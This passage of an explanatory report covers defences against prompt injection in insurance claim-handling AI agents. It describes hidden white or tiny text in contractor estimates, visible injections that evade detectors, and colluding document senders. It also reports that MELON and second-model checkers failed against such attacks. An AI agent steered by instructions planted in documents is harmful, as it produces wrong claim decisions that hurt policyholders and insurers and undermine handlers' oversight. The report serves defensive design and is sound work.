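| Extract facts separately and let code decide | Yes, if each document has its own reader | No | Yes, if another document gives a different cause |
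| Compare with independent prices | No | Yes | No |
| Show the rendered page beside the extracted text | Yes | No | No |
| Cite a source for each statement | Not if the agent simply omits the finding | No | Shows that the contractor said it |
| Run the agent again without the estimate | Probably | No | Probably |
| Review a sample of closed claims | Sometimes, after payment | Sometimes, after payment | Sometimes, after payment |

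A model can extract the cause of the damage from each document separately, and ordinary code with fixed rules can then compare the answers. If the estimate gives "burst pipe" and the engineer's report gives "slow leak", the code sends the claim to a handler.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) shows why an insurer shouldn't leave the whole decision to a model, even when nobody is attacking it. It tested six models on 3,780 motor, property and health claims, with about 23 rule judgments per claim. Doing well on individual judgments didn't reliably lead to the right decision. If a model had an independent 98% chance of getting each of 23 judgments right, it would get them all right on only 63% of claims. Code can combine the judgments correctly, but it can't fix the ones the model got wrong.

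Extraction also needs testing against hostile documents. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype that processes medical claim records in two stages, but leaves adversarial tests to future work.

An insurer can check a contractor's estimate against its own price data. If that data puts the repair at $18,400, an estimate of $25,000 is 36% too high and easy to flag. But if the insurer tolerates a 20% difference, the contractor could still charge $22,080 without being flagged. The check also needs quantities, such as the area of floor to replace, which the contractor usually supplies. For the check to be independent, the insurer has to take them from photographs or an inspection.

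**Hidden text.** Software can show the handler any words that appear in a document's extracted text but not on the visible page. When Keuper tested white and tiny text, two tools that read the PDF's text layer passed both on to the model. Reading the same page as an image removed both. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that uses a vision model to compare the extracted text with the visible page, and the recruitment firm hireEZ now uses it. General-purpose injection detectors had done poorly on résumés because the injected passage was a small part of a long text. Claim files are much longer, so those detectors may do poorly on them too.

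PhantomLint, another tool that compares extracted text with the visible page, depends on how well its text recognition works. *ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper on AI-written reviews, notes that PhantomLint can be expensive to run on many documents.

Attackers can avoid this check by leaving the text visible. In a small test in *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), which used 104 synthetic documents and a simulated screener, every injection that evaded the detector was visible to a human reader. Barach argues that attackers who evade the detector this way give up concealment. Visible text was also the most common delivery method in the web pages that Unit 42 examined, at 37.8%, though some of it was in page footers where few people would look.

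Guidewire recommends that a summary agent return each factual claim with the data field it came from, so that software can check the claim before anyone reads the summary. Its example covers premiums, coverage status, policy changes and dates, which the insurer already has in its own records. An engineer's opinion is harder to check this way, and if the summary omits the opinion, there is no statement to check. The insurer could instead make the agent answer fixed questions, including what the engineer concluded about the cause, so that a missing answer would be visible.

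Guidewire also suggests blocking summaries that score below about 70% for accuracy and adding a warning to those below about 90%. A summary with 19 correct statements and one error scores 95% and would pass without a warning, even if the error was about what caused the damage.

The insurer can run the agent again without the estimate and compare the results. Removing the estimate should change the price but not the summary of the engineer's findings. If the corrosion appears in the summary only when the estimate is left out, the estimate has affected something it shouldn't. Comparing the overall recommendations would be less useful, because honest documents are supposed to change them too.

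If the software removed all of one sender's documents in each extra run, a file with 40 documents from five outside senders would need five extra runs. This would also catch two documents from one contractor that work as a pair, but not a contractor and a policyholder who are working together. MELON, the defence that compares two runs of an agent, failed against most adaptive attacks, so an insurer shouldn't rely only on comparing runs.

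Suppose ten of the 1,000 claims an insurer closed in a month were manipulated. A random review of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and the insurer would have to review about 260 to raise that to 95%. Reviewers also have to recognise the manipulation, which means opening the original documents and the text the model received. Once the insurer finds one manipulated claim, checking the same contractor's other claims is likely to find more than another random sample would.

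Underwriters also need to review a sample of accepted applications, because an underpriced policy may never produce a claim that would reveal the mistake. They can check an applicant's loss history against the insurer's own records, but a new customer may have none.

### Whether the handler is an independent check

A handler is more likely to catch the agent's mistakes if they form a view of the claim before seeing the agent's recommendation. A handler who reads "sudden burst, approve" first may look through the file for confirmation, and may not open the engineer's report at all.

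The closest evidence comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time with a correct suggestion and about 45% with a wrong one, even though they had the image in front of them.

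Claims handlers may behave differently, since they can call the contractor or ask for more photographs. But they often work from an agent's summary and may not look at the evidence. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, handlers would let ten through if they caught 80% of the errors and 40 if they caught 20%. An insurer could measure how many errors its own handlers catch by putting wrong recommendations into a set of test claims.

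Warning handlers probably won't be enough. In an article for the German trade publication Cash-Online, Andrew Saula, head of cyber security at Baobab Insurance, cites a 2025 field study of nearly 20,000 employees in which awareness training cut phishing errors by only 1.7 percentage points. He advises staff to compare bank details, names, contract terms and loss details with the original document every time.

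A second model isn't necessarily independent either. Clusmann and colleagues had another copy of each model check the first answer and look for malicious content in the image. This didn't solve the problem for three of the four models. The checker saw both the manipulated image and the first copy's answer to it.

For disputed claims, the software could withhold the agent's recommendation until the handler has read the engineer's report and entered a conclusion about the cause. The agent would then save the handler less time. An insurer could limit the extra time by using this order only for large or borderline claims and a random sample of the rest.

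### Insurers' legal duties

An insurer remains responsible for a claim decision even if someone manipulated the agent that recommended it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together American state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and more than 20 states have issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, decisions that an insurer makes or supports with AI must comply with existing law, including the rules on unfair claims practices. The bulletin also calls for a written programme for managing the risks of the insurer's AI systems. If hidden text in a document led an insurer to refuse a valid claim, the insurer could hardly use the manipulation to excuse a poor investigation.

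The NAIC's Insurance Data Security Model Law, adopted in 2017, binds insurers only in states that have enacted it. It requires a security programme with audit trails that let the insurer reconstruct material financial transactions. Insurers must also investigate cybersecurity events, which include misuse of an information system, and report qualifying events to the regulator within 72 hours. It is debatable whether a hidden instruction in a contractor's estimate counts as misuse, because the contractor was allowed to submit the estimate but not to direct the agent. Cash-Online raises a similar question about insurance cover, since a manipulated output could be classed as a cyber incident, attempted fraud or a professional error.

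In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance on how the state's existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI, without adding new requirements. Companies should include their own and their suppliers' AI systems in their risk assessments, and consider threats to the integrity of their records as well as to confidentiality. A false claim note can therefore matter under the regulation even if no customer data leaks.

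The European insurance supervisor EIOPA published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These would normally include an agent handling household claims. EIOPA expects controls in proportion to the risk, including record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Under the EU AI Act, systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to be accurate, robust and resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs, including through inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden text in an applicant's medical report is such an input. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).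 Article 15 applies mainly to the system's provider, so an insurer that builds its own underwriting agent must meet it directly, while one that buys an agent has separate duties as its user.
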